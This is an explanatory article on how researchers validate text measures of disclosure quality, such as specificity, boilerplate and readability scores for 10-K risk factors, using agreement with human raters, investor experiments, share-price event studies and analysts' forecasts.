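# Testing measures of disclosure quality against what firms later do

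## What it means to validate a measure of disclosure quality

Disclosure quality is how much a reader can learn about a firm from the documents it publishes. Many accounting researchers now use a program to count the names, stock phrases or long sentences in a report, and treat the result as a measure of the report's disclosure quality. Validating the measure means checking it against something outside the text, such as the judgement of people who read the same report or an event at the firm a year later, and these two checks may disagree.

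### The annual report and its risk factors

Much of this research concerns the 10-K, the annual report that firms listed on US exchanges file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2005 the SEC told firms to add a section on risk factors, Item 1A, which they had previously written only when they offered securities to the public. Paul Atkins, who later became the SEC's chair, supported the rule as a commissioner. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins (2026) recalled that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Item 1A, which he describes as disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers", is now, on average, one of the longest sections of the 10-K.

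The SEC complains that much of the text in risk-factor disclosures could apply to any firm. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes the case of Eagle Materials, a building-materials firm that had warned that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called the passage "too broad and generic" and wrote that he could not see why the risk would be unique to the firm.

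The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) later required firms to put risks that could apply to any company at the end of the risk-factor section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Firms whose risk factors run past 15 pages must also add a summary of at most two pages. As justification, the SEC complained that firms often disclose much the same risks as others in their industry without tailoring them. It also cited a study by Beatty and colleagues, which found that the word count of risk-factor sections grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, compared with about 10% for the other sections of the 10-K.

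Firms have a reason to write this way. Several commenters told the SEC that long sections help to limit legal exposure, and US law shields forward-looking statements that come with meaningful cautionary language. A warning that is uninformative to investors may therefore still help a firm in court. The 2020 rule did little to change that. According to Atkins, many firms kept their long sections and added a summary at the front, and at many large companies the section grew. FindLaw's text of the rule, current as of January 2025, still only "discouraged" generic risks. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of the regulation that contains the rule.

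### What the scores count

Calling a disclosure "generic" is a complaint about its wording, so researchers have tried to measure this from the text. Hope and colleagues measure the specificity of Item 1A by counting the names of persons, places and organisations, along with percentages, dollar amounts, times and dates, and dividing by the number of words. Naming Microsoft as a supplier and China as the market adds to the count, but writing "one supplier" and "one of our geographic segments" does not. The measure is clearly appealing, but it has the equally clear weakness that a list of office addresses would score very well.

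In *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, Aikawa and Yoshida (2026) measure standardization as the share of a document's words that are in formulaic sentences. They count a sentence as formulaic if it contains an eight-word run that appears in at least 30% of all firms' filings for the year. These cut-offs are conventions, and Dyer and colleagues had used four-word runs and a 75% threshold for English 10-Ks. Year-over-year similarity compares a firm's report with its own report from the year before. It pairs each sentence with its closest match in the earlier report, adds up the edits needed to turn one into the other, and gives a score near 1 when the text has barely changed. Critics call both standardized and repeated text "boilerplate", although a firm can repeat text for years that is highly specific to it.

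Measures of tone and uncertainty count words from a list, such as negative words or words like "risk" and "uncertain", so the choice of list matters a good deal. *In Search of Meaning* (2019) reviews Loughran and McDonald's finding that *Harvard-IV-4 TagNeg*, a general-purpose list of negative words, does badly on 10-Ks because almost three-quarters of its entries are not normally negative in finance. Readability measures give better scores to short sentences and plain words. The best known, the Fog index, estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. The average 10-K scores above 19, which on the usual interpretation makes it unreadable. Loughran and McDonald doubt that a formula based on sentence length suits financial reports as well as it suits novels.

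A broader worry, which *FinTruthQA* (2024) raises about the traditional measures, is that they mostly capture the amount of information or its basic sentiment. They also fail to move together. In 2019 Japan's Financial Services Agency required firms to describe their risks specifically, in plain language and in line with their strategy. Aikawa and Yoshida followed 1,977 listed firms from four years before the reform to five years after it:

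| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of characters) | 7.655 | 8.145 |
| Specificity | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 7.946 | 7.766 |
| Standardization | 0.329 | 0.328 |
| Year-over-year similarity | 0.957 | 0.922 |

The typical firm's text grew about 60% longer. Firms also revised their text more from year to year, which looks like progress. But the text became harder to read and slightly less specific, and it stayed as formulaic as before. Officials and critics can therefore disagree about whether disclosure improved, depending on which row of the table they prefer, and counting more words won't resolve the disagreement.

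People have begun to score a newer kind of document, the AI safety framework, in a similar way. This is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain and notes that outside assessments of whether developers comply remain limited. A vagueness score rates how much a framework's wording leaves open about what the developer must do. For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives "we may consider" a lower mark than "we will".

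### Agreement with readers and prediction of events

The easiest check is to compare the measure with people's ratings. Hope and colleagues randomly drew 95 risk-factor sections, 19 from each fifth of their program's specificity ranking, and had accounting students rate how specific each one was. Over 94 responses, the correlation between the students' ratings and the program's was 0.51, which is respectable but leaves about three-quarters of the variation in one unexplained by the other. The ratings support the claim that the program measures what people mean by "specific", but they don't show whether specific text is useful to investors.

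Psychologists distinguish construct validity from predictive validity, a distinction that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the idea it stands for, and the usual evidence is agreement with human raters. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure taken now tracks an outcome observed later. Finance researchers often establish construct validity and then treat the measure as if it also had predictive validity.

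Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), in *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, tested that habit using sentiment rather than disclosure quality. They collected roughly 70,500 messages from X on 845 securities class actions, lawsuits by shareholders who claim that a firm misled them. Five tools scored how negative each message was, and one person labelled 400 of the messages by hand. For the firms with usable price data, they also computed the part of each day's share return that the overall market did not explain.

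The language model Claude Haiku agreed with the human labels far more than FinBERT, a smaller model trained on financial news. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, were 0.74 and 0.08. But when each tool sorted messages only into negative, neutral and positive, FinBERT's scores had the strongest correlation with the next day's return, at −0.047, compared with −0.023 for Claude Haiku.

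This evidence is weak because the correlations are tiny, the authors did not test whether the tools differ by more than chance, and each tool's figure comes from a different set of days. When the authors held the days fixed and used graded scores, agreement with the human labels corresponded about equally well to same-day and next-day returns. The evidence still supports the modest conclusion that a tool's agreement with readers does not by itself show how well it predicts, so researchers have to check both.

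Much is already known about any listed firm, so a text measure used for prediction must also have incremental validity, meaning that it adds to what is known. This can be difficult to achieve, as research on bankruptcy shows. Ravula (2021), in *Text Analysis in Financial Disclosures*, describes two families of models that use no text. One uses accounting ratios, as in Altman's 1968 z-score, and the other infers the chance of failure from market prices. A market-based model by Hillegeist and colleagues outperformed the z-score, and later work found the two approaches complementary. Passages expressing concern about debt may well precede bankruptcy, but the balance sheet already shows the debt. On the strictest theory of efficient markets, prices already reflect all public information, so the text can add nothing. Ravula nevertheless argues for using text because accounting figures describe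 the past and managers can manipulate them.

To test a text measure, researchers fit one model without it and another with it, then compare the two on firms that were not used to fit either model. They often report the comparison as AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random firm that later suffered the predicted event above a random firm that did not. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5.

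### Which outcome?

Validating a measure this way requires an outcome to predict, and researchers have used many. They include the movement of share prices around the filing date, the errors of analysts, data breaches, bankruptcies, restatements (a firm's corrections of financial reports it has already published), enforcement actions for fraud, court rulings, the SEC's own comment letters, and emissions that firms had promised to cut. These outcomes are evidence of different things. A jump in the share price suggests that investors found news in the document, or thought they did. A bankruptcy is easy to verify, but its causes lie mostly outside the document. A restatement shows that earlier figures were wrong, but a firm can report wrong figures in very specific prose. Judges do assess the wording, but by the legal standard of whether it protects the firm from a lawsuit. A score could therefore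 predict one of these outcomes and fail to predict another without any error in either study.

An extra difficulty with risk disclosure is that there is no settling up afterwards, an observation Hope and colleagues cite from Schrand and Elliott. If a firm forecasts earnings of two dollars a share and earns one, the forecast was clearly wrong, but a warning that its factory might burn down isn't wrong just because the factory still stands. One firm's warning can almost never be scored alone, so the evidence has to come from comparing the rate of fires among many firms that warned with the rate among many that did not.

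### How much risk, or how well described

Even if a text measure predicts trouble beyond what the accounting and market data predict, it may measure only risk rather than disclosure quality.

Campbell and colleagues counted risk-related words in Item 1A and found, as Hope and colleagues report, that firms with more of them later had more volatile share prices, even after allowing for past volatility. This counts against the view that risk factors are uninformative. But the word count measures exposure, or how much risk a firm carries. A drug company with one product awaiting approval will write more about failure than a supermarket chain will, and will fail more often, regardless of how well its lawyers write.

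Specificity has the same problem. Hope and colleagues define it as the detail a firm gives about a risk once it has decided to disclose that risk, which is a definition of quality. But in their data, specificity was higher at riskier firms and at firms that used more risk-related words, and lower at large firms and at firms that spent heavily on research, which have more to lose by informing competitors. A raw correlation between specificity and later losses would therefore reflect these differences between firms as well as the quality of their disclosure.

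Even the sign of a correlation between specific disclosure and later data breaches would be hard to interpret. If firms with specific texts suffered more breaches, a critic of the measure could say that detailed disclosure doesn't indicate a well-run firm, while a defender could reply that the firms with the most to disclose had disclosed it honestly. If they suffered fewer, the defender could credit good management, while the critic could say that these firms had little to hide. Because both sides could explain either result, the correlation wouldn't test disclosure quality.

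### Do warnings mean more when the score is high?

A better question is whether a firm's statements track events more closely when its text scores well. Let Y be the event, F what the document warns of, and Q the quality score. The regression is

Y = a + bF + cQ + d(F×Q)

Here b is the difference in the event between firms that warn and firms that do not, when Q is zero. The coefficient d is the change in that difference for each unit of Q. If warnings are more informative in texts with high scores, d is positive. The coefficient c is the change in the event for each unit of Q among firms that do not warn, so it can again reflect differences in the firms' exposure.

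An invented example makes the point. Take 100 firms with specific texts and 100 with vague ones. In each group half the firms warn that they might lose a supplier. A year later the share that has lost one is as follows:

| | Firms that warned | Firms that did not | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific texts | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Vague texts | 18% | 17% | 17.5% |

An investor who read the specific texts could have sorted those firms into two sets, one with six times the risk of the other, while an investor who read the vague texts would have learned almost nothing. With the warning as the only predictor, AUROC is about 0.72 for the specific group and 0.51 for the vague group. But anyone who tests whether specificity itself predicts the loss of a supplier will find no relationship, because both groups average 17.5%, and may well report that the measure has failed.

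The regression reflects this pattern. If F is 1 for a warning and Q is 1 for a specific text, then a is 17%, the rate among firms with vague texts and no warning, and b is 1 percentage point. The interaction d is 24 points, the 25-point gap among specific texts minus the 1-point gap among vague ones. The coefficient c is −12 points, which is 5% minus 17%. It compares specific with vague texts only among firms that gave no warning, so it does not show that specific firms are safer in general. If F is measured from its average of one half instead of from zero, c becomes 0 while d is still 24. Because c depends on where the researcher puts the zero, it is a poor basis for judging a disclosure measure.

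Disappointingly few tests take this form, although Hope and colleagues' test of analysts' price forecasts does. Part of the reason must be that such tests need a lot of data. With 50 firms in each of the four cells, the 95% confidence interval around the 24-point effect runs from about 4 to 44 points, and that effect is far larger than anyone should expect. An effect half the size would need roughly four times as many firms for the same confidence.

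The test also needs some firms to warn and others to stay silent. If every firm with a vague text warns of losing a supplier, which is roughly what the SEC complains of, there are no silent firms to compare them with, and d cannot be estimated. A researcher then has to grade the warnings, for example by prominence or length, and the grading itself needs checking.

A positive d also does not prove that the wording is why the warnings track events. A firm that depends on one supplier can easily name it and foresee the risk, so its warnings would track events even if it left the name out. To address this, researchers can compare firms with similar risks, or let the effect of a warning vary with the kind of business as well as with Q. d can also be biased downward, because managers who have written down exactly which supplier might fail may go and find a second one. If that prevents the disruption,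 their good warning will count in the data as a false alarm.

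## Ratings and experiments with human readers

Hope and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between their program's specificity scores and students' ratings. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the program and a student would agree on which of two randomly chosen risk-factor sections is more specific about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

Some of the mismatch must come from the students. With 94 responses for 95 sections, one person seems to have rated each section, so there is no second rating to measure how well students agree. If the correlation between two students' ratings were only 0.5, even a program that matched their shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with a single student's ratings. Averaging reduces this noise, and the mean student rating fell steadily from the fifth of sections the program scored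 as most specific to the fifth it scored as least specific. The score therefore looks good enough to compare large groups of firms, but it is too rough to judge whether a single firm's risk factors are vague.

The 95% confidence interval around the correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.65. The sample was also narrow, since every section had between 1,200 and 2,000 words. That is a few pages, whereas the SEC worries most about sections longer than 15 pages. The raters were senior accounting undergraduates and doctoral students, who may read more patiently than most shareholders. In any check of this kind, instructions that tell raters to look for what the program counts can also raise the agreement between the raters and the program. The same caution applies to researchers' ratings of AI safety frameworks.

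As further support, Hope and colleagues cite a September 2015 lawsuit in which shareholders faulted the online furniture retailer Wayfair for not naming a specific competitor, Overstock, in its risk factors. The researchers infer that investors regard such names as material. This is weak evidence, since lawyers drafting a complaint will look for any omission they can find.

### Changing the text but not the firm

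In its 2009 annual report, Yahoo named Google, Microsoft, AOL and Facebook as its main competitors. Google's report for the same year mentioned only general-purpose search engines, social networking sites and providers of online products and services. If investors worried more about Yahoo after reading these reports, it might have been because Yahoo named its competitors or because of Yahoo's business itself.

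An experiment can separate the two explanations. The researcher invents one firm, writes two versions of its disclosure, and randomly assigns each reader to one version. Random assignment spreads cautious and bold readers across the two groups, so if the groups' average judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the text. Firm size, industry and actual risk can't explain it, because they are the same for every reader.

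*The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (Arikan, 2021) used this design with 170 online participants and an invented travel agency, HiddenEscapes. Both versions of the agency's risk disclosure warned of intense competition. The specific version named two rival agencies, mentioned elderly customers, and added that a competitor had started to advertise on television. The generic version referred to "other online travel agencies", "certain customers" and brand recognition. Some randomly chosen participants first read a magazine article about competition among online travel agencies.

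The specific warning lowered the stated likelihood of investing by 1.3 points on an 11-point scale, or about 0.6 standard deviations, among participants who had read the article, but made almost no difference among the others. Arikan concludes that specificity matters only when readers already know something about the risk.

That conclusion is less certain than the 1.3-point gap. Arikan dropped 25 participants who did not mention competition when they summarised the article, a test that only people given the article could fail. This left 69 attentive readers in one group and 101 readers of mixed attentiveness in the other. The specific warning may simply work on people who read carefully.

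Firms also describe how they manage their risks, and detail in these descriptions had the opposite effect. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fruitless effort?*, gave 96 MBA students the same warnings about an invented food company, A&M, but varied its plans for managing the risks. The generic plan for food safety included "optimizing its food safety testing methods". The specific plan described a testing centre and more than 1,400 batches of inspections in 2021, all of which passed. A third group saw no plans.

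On a scale from 0 to 10 that combined willingness to invest with the attractiveness of the investment, the students who saw no plans averaged 5.06. Generic plans raised this only to 5.31, a difference well within chance, and specific plans raised it to 6.27. A second experiment, with 43 students, used specific and generic plans of similar length. The two studies' results were as follows:

| Experiment | Generic text | Specific text |
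|---|---|---|
| Travel agency's warning, after the article | 4.55 | 3.24 |
| Travel agency's warning, without the article | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Food company's plans, first experiment | 5.31 | 6.27 |
| Food company's plans, second experiment | 5.10 | 7.29 |

The travel agency's figures are adjusted for how attractive each participant found the firm before reading the warning. The food company's figures are simple averages and are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of specific rather than generic plans runs from almost zero to 1.9 points in the first experiment and from 0.7 to 3.6 points in the second.

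Some of the effect may come from readers overlooking the generic text. Another group in the second experiment received generic plans without a numbered list. Only 7 of the 14 students in that group correctly said whether the material contained risk management plans.

A more serious problem is that the two versions differ in their facts as well as their wording. A reader who learns that a food company passed every inspection has good reason to like it more. The second experiment matched the versions' length, but the specific version still reported up to $10 million of spending on testing and up to a million new customers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that boilerplate carries less information and reply that real reports differ in the same way. That is a fair defence of the experiment's realism. But although the experiment separates the effect of the text from the effect of the firm, it cannot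 show whether readers responded to the style or to the good news.

Together, the two studies suggest that detail makes whatever a text describes easier to imagine, whether that is a threat or a remedy. Participants in both rated the specific texts as easier to picture. But this does not fully explain the results of Yoo and Tan (2025), in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*. They varied both specificity and "causal focus", meaning whether a disclosure focuses on the causes of a risk or on its consequences. Specificity made investors more willing to invest when the text focused on causes, and less willing when it focused on consequences.

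Yoo and Tan's explanation is that specific causes make a risk feel knowable, while specific consequences make it feel more like bad luck. A hypothetical firm might write that its only supplier, Acme, has one factory in Osaka, which gives an investor something to look into and perhaps monitor. If the firm writes instead that a stoppage would cost $40 million and close its plant in Ohio, the investor learns how bad a stoppage could be but not how likely it is. Yoo (2018), in an earlier thesis of the same title, found that judgements of management's credibility moved in the same two directions.

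This is hard to reconcile with Arikan's result. Naming rivals that advertise on television put readers off, even though such rivals seem to be causes of a risk. The two studies used materials that differ in many ways, and their results don't show which difference matters.

The specificity score counts a name such as Acme and an amount such as $40 million alike, so two disclosures can get the same score and push investors in opposite directions. Investors' willingness to invest is therefore a poor test of the score. Hope and colleagues avoid this problem in their market tests by using the size of the share-price movement and ignoring its direction.

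### Persuasion and accuracy

Even a clean experiment on willingness to invest would not show whether the readers had judged correctly. HiddenEscapes and A&M are fictional, so there is no true level of risk to compare with readers' judgments. Miao and colleagues could write that every batch passed without inspecting any biscuits. A real firm could lie in the same way or, more plausibly, report only the inspection figure that made it look good, and readers would find the specific claim just as easy to picture.

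Hope and colleagues state that their analysis assumes firms can give or withhold detail but cannot disclose anything false or misleading. Under that assumption, readers who put more weight on specific text are putting more weight on true information. If firms can in fact mislead, relying more on specific text may leave readers worse off.

In the second half of Arikan's experiment, participants read a news report that HiddenEscapes had lost market share, revenue and share value, and then answered more questions. Those who had read the specific warning were less surprised, with an average rating of 3.15 compared with 4.24. Their rating of management's credibility also fell less, by 0.26 points compared with 0.78, although this difference is at the edge of statistical significance. Arikan takes these results as evidence that specific warnings are more useful for decisions.

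But Arikan had decided that the risk would come true for everyone. If HiddenEscapes had prospered, the readers put off by the specific warning would have been the ones who misjudged it. As Arikan points out, the generic warning also covered more possible threats than the specific one. The readers who saw more risk in the specific version were therefore not responding to a wider danger. Arikan compares this to a finding by Johnson and colleagues that people would pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

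In an older experiment, investors' choices can be checked against something closer to a right answer. Since 2010 the SEC has required firms to describe their board's role in overseeing risk, and some commenters warned that detailed descriptions could give investors false comfort. Demek (2014), in *Examining the Effects of Varying Levels of Similar or Dissimilar Detail*, showed nonprofessional investors two firms with the same oversight practices but different levels of risk. The investors put more of their money into the low-risk firm in every condition except the one in which the high-risk firm described its practices in more detail than the low-risk firm. In that condition, they put more into the high-risk firm.

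This supports the commenters' worry, since the other firm was also doing everything the extra detail described. In this experiment the detail led investors to the riskier firm, though outside the laboratory a firm that describes its oversight at length may well take it more seriously. When both firms gave a lot of detail, neither gained, which suggests that a firm's advantage from specific wording could disappear once its competitors write the same way.

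Detail can also make bad news seem less bad. An American Accounting Association summary describes an experiment on weaknesses in internal controls, the checks a firm uses to keep its accounts correct. Nonprofessional investors saw a weakness as less negative when the firm presented it prominently and broke it down into its individual deficiencies. Their change in opinion doesn't show whether the breakdown gave them reassuring information about the weakness or only made management look candid.

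An experiment needs both safe and risky firms to show whether specific texts make readers' judgments more accurate or only persuade them. Suppose that readers of vague texts rate their willingness to invest at 6 for a safe firm and 5 for a risky one. If specific texts raise these ratings to 7 and 6, readers have become more willing to invest in both firms but no better at telling them apart. They have become better at it if the ratings move to 7 and 3. The gain in accuracy is the increase in the gap between the two ratings, which is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. This increase is the same kind of interaction as the coefficient d in the regression of events on warnings.

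Researchers could run such a test on old reports from real firms whose later history is known, replacing the firms' names with invented ones so that readers cannot remember what happened. They could then ask readers for the probability of a particular event, such as the loss of a supplier, and compare the answers with what happened. This would penalise both needless alarm and false comfort, whereas asking readers how willing they are to invest does not.

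The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* summarises an experiment that has a standard for when readers should worry more. One hundred retail investors spent about 20 minutes each on a modified 10-K. Adding the SEC's two-page risk summary did not change their assessment of risk, but adding links between the risk factors and the lines of the accounts they affect raised perceived risk "when appropriate". This is better evidence of improved judgement than a general rise in willingness to invest, but it does not directly support specificity scores, because the links changed how readers found information rather than how the firm worded it.

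Other recent work still focuses on investor behaviour. The trial *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior Mechanisms* is planned for November 2025 to April 2026. Its registry entry describes a survey with hypothetical investments that is meant to explain why risk warnings placed in context change what investors do.

The links in *Connecting the Dots* made no significant difference to 92 professional investors, perhaps because professionals already connect the risks to the accounts on their own. Most of the experiments on wording used students or other nonprofessionals, so the effects they found may be smaller among people who manage large funds. But nonprofessionals own a substantial part of some markets. Miao and colleagues cite an estimate that retail investors held 34% of the tradable shares in China's A-share market in 2021. How much wording moves prices will therefore depend partly on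 who is trading.

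## Stock-market reactions and analysts' forecasts

In the experiments on wording, small groups of readers judged invented firms and had little or nothing of their own at stake. A share price reflects the judgements of everyone who trades the share, and traders lose money when they are wrong. Many accounting researchers therefore test a disclosure measure by looking at how the share price moves when a firm files the document.

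### How an event study works

An event study estimates how far an event moved a share price, after removing the movement that would probably have happened anyway. The researcher first uses past data to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. The Fama-French three-factor model, a common choice, also allows for differences in returns between small and large firms, and between firms whose shares are cheap or expensive relative to the value in their accounts. From these estimates the researcher calculates an expected return for the days around the filing. The rest is the abnormal return:

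abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The usual window is three trading days, from the day before the filing to the day after. If a share rises 3% over those days and the model predicted 1%, its abnormal return is +2%. The window is short so that few other events, such as a lawsuit, a product launch or the loss of a chief executive, fall within it.

Hope and colleagues take the absolute value of this return, so a fall of 2% counts the same as a rise of 2%. They base this choice on a model by Heinle and Smith, in which investors are unsure how variable a firm's cash flows are. Investors in the model give more weight to precise disclosures than to noisy ones, so precise disclosures should move the price more. But the model doesn't predict the direction. Investors may learn that the risk is bigger than they thought, which lowers the price, or just become less unsure about it, which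 raises the price. If half the firms' prices rose 2% and half fell 2%, the average signed abnormal return would be zero even though every filing had moved a price.

The absolute value also doesn't show whether investors liked what they read. A 4% fall after a specific warning counts as much in favour of specificity as a 4% rise. The test therefore can't support the title of Kellogg Insight's plain-language account of the study, *Investors Prefer It When Corporations Are Specific about the Risk They Face* (2017).

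Random movements also no longer cancel out, because the test uses absolute returns. In Hope and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation of a firm's daily returns averaged about 3%. If returns are roughly normal and independent from day to day, such a share will move by about 4% on average over any three days, with or without a filing. The average absolute abnormal return around the 10-K was also 4%, so most of what the test measures is probably ordinary fluctuation, which makes any effect of the wording harder to detect.

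### Specific text and the size of the price move

The sample contains 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. Hope and colleagues regressed the absolute abnormal return on the specificity of Item 1A and 21 other variables, and allowed for differences between years and industries. The other variables include the firm's size, debt and past volatility, the length and readability of the 10-K, and the price reaction to the firm's earnings announcement, which usually comes before the 10-K.

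The coefficient on specificity was 0.0267. Specificity averaged about 0.05, or five specific words in every hundred, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. An increase of one standard deviation, or three more specific words per hundred, is associated with an extra price move of about 0.08 percentage points (8 basis points). On a $50 share, the average move would go from $2.00 to $2.04. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15 basis points, so the effect is small but probably real.

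The same regression also gives coefficients for several other text measures, and multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its measure puts them on one scale. The t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 or below about -2 as statistically significant.

| Text measure | Change in price move per standard deviation (basis points) | t-statistic |
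|---|---|---|
| Specificity of Item 1A | 8 | 2.4 |
| Specificity of the rest of the 10-K | 8 | 2.6 |
| Risk-related words in Item 1A | 8 | 1.3 |
| Mentions of "risk" in the 10-K | −1 | −0.2 |
| Fog index of the 10-K | 3 | 0.8 |
| Length of the 10-K | 20 | 4.1 |

Of the measures in the table, the number of words in the 10-K is the most closely related to the size of the price move. Firms probably write more when more has happened to them, and prices move more for the same reason. This is more plausible than treating length as a sign of quality, which the SEC would be unlikely to accept after spending years asking firms to write less. The same explanation could also apply to specificity, because a firm that has just borrowed $300 million or closed a plant in March has more amounts and dates to report.

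The results for the score's separate components are consistent with this. Hope and colleagues found that the numerical items (amounts, percentages, dates and times) had a highly significant relation with the price move, which was strongest for amounts and dates. The names of people, places and organisations had no significant relation with it. This test therefore gives little support to the critics' favourite examples of specific disclosure, such as naming a competitor or a supplier.

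Hope and colleagues took several steps to rule out that specificity only stands in for some other feature of the firm. The most useful was to rerun the regression on changes from one year to the next, which removes any stable difference between firms, such as how careful they are. Firms whose text became more specific had larger price moves than in the year before. Events that change both the text and the price could also explain this result.

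They also ran a placebo test. Firms did not have to include risk factors in their 10-Ks from 2001 to 2004, so the researchers gave each firm's reports from those years the specificity score of its 2006 report. Investors could not have reacted to text that the firm had not yet written, so if the score still predicted price moves, it would have to reflect something else about the firm.

The placebo test by Hope and colleagues would probably have missed a spurious effect as large as the one they were worried about. The placebo coefficient was 0.0115, with a t-statistic of 0.57, and its 95% confidence interval, based on 4,158 observations, runs from about −0.03 to 0.05. The coefficient from the real data, 0.0267, falls well inside that range, so the placebo result is less reassuring than Hope and colleagues take it to be.

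Hope and colleagues also suggest that firms with secrets to protect have too little incentive to give useful detail, but their evidence for this calls for similar caution. Specificity was positively related to price moves only among the 8,820 observations from firms that reported no research spending. Among the other 6,045, the relation was slightly negative. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for trading volume but not for price moves.

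Trading volume gives some further support. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with about 2% more trading than usual in the three days around the filing, a result of borderline statistical significance. Volume adds to the evidence from prices because it rises when investors disagree about what the news means, even if the price doesn't change. For the same reason, heavy trading doesn't show that the text made anyone's estimate more accurate.

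### Analysts' price ranges

Accuracy is easier to study with forecasts, because each forecast can be compared with what happened. Since 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give three values for a share a year ahead: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. Hope and colleagues collected 627 of these analyses by hand, 260 for firms in the top fifth of specificity and 367 for firms in the bottom fifth. They calculated two quantities:

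spread = (bull value − bear value) / base value

surprise = |actual return − return implied by the base value|

Suppose a share trades at $100 and the analyst gives a base value of $110, a bull value of $140 and a bear value of $80. The spread is 60/110, or 0.55. If the share trades at $85 a year later, the return is −15% instead of the +10% implied by the base case, a surprise of 25 percentage points. An analyst who can judge risk should give wide spreads to the firms that later produce large surprises. Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan had already found that Morgan Stanley's analysts did so on average.

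In Hope and colleagues' sample, wider spreads went with larger surprises mainly at firms that described their risk factors specifically. At these firms, a spread one standard deviation (0.31) wider went with a surprise about 5 percentage points larger. At firms with vague descriptions, the increase was only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The average surprise was 20 points.

This is the study's best evidence that specificity measures something useful, since it has the interaction form and concerns whether readers could tell risky firms from safe ones. It also addresses, at least partly, the concern raised by the experiments that detail merely persuades. But the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats years as separate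 groups and the data cover only five years, including the financial crisis.

Hope and colleagues claim more than their results support when they write that analysts' errors were significantly lower at firms with specific text. They cite a coefficient of −0.046, but its t-statistic in their results table is −1.4, which is not significant. The coefficient also applies only to an analyst whose bull and bear values are identical, and no analyst makes such a forecast. At the average spread of 0.63, adding the interaction turns the estimate positive, so surprises at firms with specific text were if anything about 2 points larger. The results suggest that analysts knew better where to expect surprises, but they don't show that analysts had fewer of them.

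It is also unclear whether the analysts learned anything from Item 1A. One of Hope and colleagues' examples of specific text comes from Williams Controls, which made parts for heavy trucks. Its 2007 report named five customers and gave each one's share of sales, from 17% for Volvo down to 6% for Caterpillar. In their example of vague text, Tennant wrote only that it bought some components from a single supplier. A business that depends on five truck makers may be easier to model, and an analyst who covers it will know who they are without reading the risk factors.

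### The amount of risk text

Some older studies measure how much firms write about risk rather than how well. Besides linking risk-related words to later volatility, Campbell and colleagues (2014) found, according to Hope and colleagues, that firms with more of these words later had higher betas, meaning that their shares moved more strongly with the market. Kravet and Muslu (2013) looked at year-to-year changes in the whole 10-K. When firms added sentences containing words of uncertainty, their shares tended to become more volatile, and trading around the filing date rose.

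When managers foresee a danger and write about it, these results can't show whether investors learn of it from the text or some other way. The word count measures exposure in either case.

A footnote in Hope and colleagues' paper reports a test that comes closer to disclosure quality, using the direction of the price move as well as its size. More risk text went with lower abnormal returns at filing, as Campbell and colleagues had found, and the relation was stronger when the text was specific (t = 1.96). This test deserved more prominence, since it is more informative than the main result on absolute returns because it connects the wording to what the firm was warning about.

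The same risk disclosure can look good or bad for investors depending on the market measure used. Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, note that Campbell and colleagues also linked more risk text to narrower bid-ask spreads. Dealers widen this spread, the gap between the prices at which they will buy and sell a share, when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. More risk text thus went with more volatile prices but a smaller advantage for insiders. The effect may differ again for lenders. Lyle and colleagues report that Chiu, Guan and Kim found that the SEC's requirement reduced uncertainty about firms' credit risk.

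Lyle and colleagues' own study uses another measure, the variance risk premium. Investors can buy contracts that protect them against a share becoming more volatile. These contracts usually cost more than the later volatility justifies, and the excess is the premium. It should be higher when investors are less sure how risky a firm is. The SEC requires a heading for each risk factor, so the researchers used a program to count the headings each firm had added or deleted since the previous year's report. Using data from 2006 to 2019, they matched firms with many changes to similar firms with few.

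Firms that changed more of their risk factors had a lower premium, while the word counts used in earlier research were not significantly related to it. Lyle and colleagues report consistent results when they use expected volatility in place of actual volatility, which makes it less likely that the finding is partly arithmetic. The premium subtracts the volatility that later occurred, and a firm that adds risk factors may be about to have a volatile year, so its premium could fall even if investors were no better informed.

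Even the direction of the relation between risk disclosure and volatility is unsettled. Koelbl and colleagues used a topic model, a program that sorts text into recurring themes, on the risk factors of US real-estate investment trusts from 2005 to 2019. Most of the risks they identified were associated with lower volatility after firms disclosed them, a result they call counterintuitive. Real-estate trusts are an unusual group, and identifying themes is different from counting words. Still, it would be unwise to assume that informative risk disclosure must either raise or lower a share's volatility.

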